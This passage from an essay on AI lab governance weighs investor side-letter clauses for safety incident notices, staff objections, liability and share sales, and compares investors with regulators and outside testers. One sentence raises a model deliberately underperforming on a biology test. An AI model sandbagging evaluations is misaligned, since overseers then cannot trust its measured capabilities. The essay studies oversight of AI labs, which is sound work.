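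In April, the fund would hear about the break-in four days before the newspaper published its story. Without the clause, it would have learned of the break-in from that story, and a Section 220 lawsuit might have produced the log entry in July at the earliest.

### How a lab could comply and disclose almost nothing

A lab might insist on replacing the listed incidents with "any incident that the Company rates as severe". If a manager rates the hospital break-in as moderate on 11 April, because a skilled intruder might have managed without the model, the lab owes the fund no notice and can truthfully report no severe incidents in its next certificate. Even an honest manager who reads hundreds of reports a month, and knows that a severe rating means a call to investors, will find reasons to choose a lower rating.

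If the fund can't get a fixed list, it should ask that the reviewer read the whole log every quarter, including the minor entries. The reviewer might not find the hospital case until the end of June, but managers who expected that check would probably rate entries more carefully.

Even with a list, the lab could argue that the intruder had only asked the model some questions and hadn't "used" it to break in. But it would be harder to argue this in good faith than to assign a low rating, and the reviewer could see the entry and disagree.

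Objections can also go unreported in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose the February summary embarrasses the chief executive, who asks the safety team to raise concerns in person from now on. Before the next release, the safety lead objects over lunch. Paragraph 2 requires a note of the conversation, but nobody outside the lab would know if the chief executive didn't write one. Or the safety lead might complain only to a manager who isn't an officer, and the clause wouldn't apply. In both cases, the certificate would report no objections.

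The fund could ask the lab to have everyone who led a test sign a statement agreeing or disagreeing with the release. A missing signature would then be visible. Some staff would still be afraid to disagree under their own names, so the reviewer should be able to speak to them privately.

More troublingly, staff at an honest lab might also write less if they knew that investors could learn what they wrote, and the lab would then make worse decisions. A drafter worried about this could remove paragraph 2 and rely on the private interviews. The fund would lose access to the memo's wording but might get franker answers.

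### Liability and share sales

Some funds' lawyers would advise against receiving these records at all. If the model later hurt someone, the victim's lawyers might argue that the fund knew of the danger and financed the lab anyway.

American law generally doesn't hold stockholders responsible for a company's wrongs merely because they knew about them. The risk grows when a stockholder directs what the company does, so a right to information is safer than a veto over releases. A fund that read about the objection in the summary on 24 February and then pressed the directors to release the model on time would be in a much weaker position in court than one that asked for a delay. A fund that did nothing might also have to explain why to its own investors.

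Having this information also makes it harder for the fund to sell its shares. Suppose the fund has agreed to sell a million shares at $50 each when the notice of 13 April arrives. Completing the sale without telling the buyer could be fraud, so the fund would have to tell the buyer in confidence or wait until the news is public. The same problem arises if the fund learns that a model has passed every test and then buys shares cheaply from a former employee who doesn't know.

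This burdens investors in a private company less than investors in a listed one, because they trade rarely and often need the company's permission to do so. A fund that wants to stay free to trade could let the reviewer hold the summaries and ask for them only when it has no sale planned, but it would then learn of some dangers too late to object.

### Would a lab agree?

The example lab probably wouldn't agree to a clause covering safety records in a round where investors offer more money than it wants, because it could give the fund's allocation to an investor that asked for fewer rights. The lab would also consider that it might have to show the side letter to new investors in the next round. Any investor with a "most favoured" term, which promises it terms as good as anyone else's, might claim the same clause.

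A fund with little bargaining power can ask for only paragraphs 3 and 5, which would give it incident notices and a certificate. The lab already has most of the facts it would need to provide them. Several funds could also make the request together through one lawyer. If the lab accepts, the disclosure of side letters starts to help investors, since later ones can ask for a term the lab has already operated under.

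A large investor who hasn't yet paid could reasonably raise the subject of a safety records clause now, while OpenAI is still short of buyers for its current round. But the labs most willing to sign such a clause will often be those that already share a good deal, and a lab with something to hide will look for other investors.

### Are investors the right readers?

The most serious objection is that investors have the wrong motives. The example fund gets 1% of the lab's value if the release goes well, but it loses nothing if the model does $10 billion of harm to strangers and the lab never has to pay for it. An investor might even read a safety lead's memo and urge the lab to release the model before a rival reaches the market or a regulator hears of the problem.

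Most funds also lack the skill to interpret safety records. An analyst who can find an error in a set of accounts may not be able to tell whether a model was unable to pass a biology test or deliberately underperformed. Using a reviewer solves much of this problem, but it also raises the question of why the records should go to investors instead of outside testers or regulators.

Outside testers and regulators are probably better recipients of safety records than investors are for preventing harm. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents from every lab, including those whose investors never asked, and may be able to act on what it reads. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If the hospital break-in met the law's definition, the example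 lab would have until 25 April to report it. But that rule doesn't require a lab to report a staff objection if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Outside testers can act earlier, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4. But they often depend on the lab's permission for access, and a lab can stop inviting testers it finds difficult. Investors can help by making testers' access a condition of investing. A fund that can get only one commitment from a lab should probably ask for a qualified outsider to see the full test results before each release and report directly to the board, even if the fund never sees the results itself.
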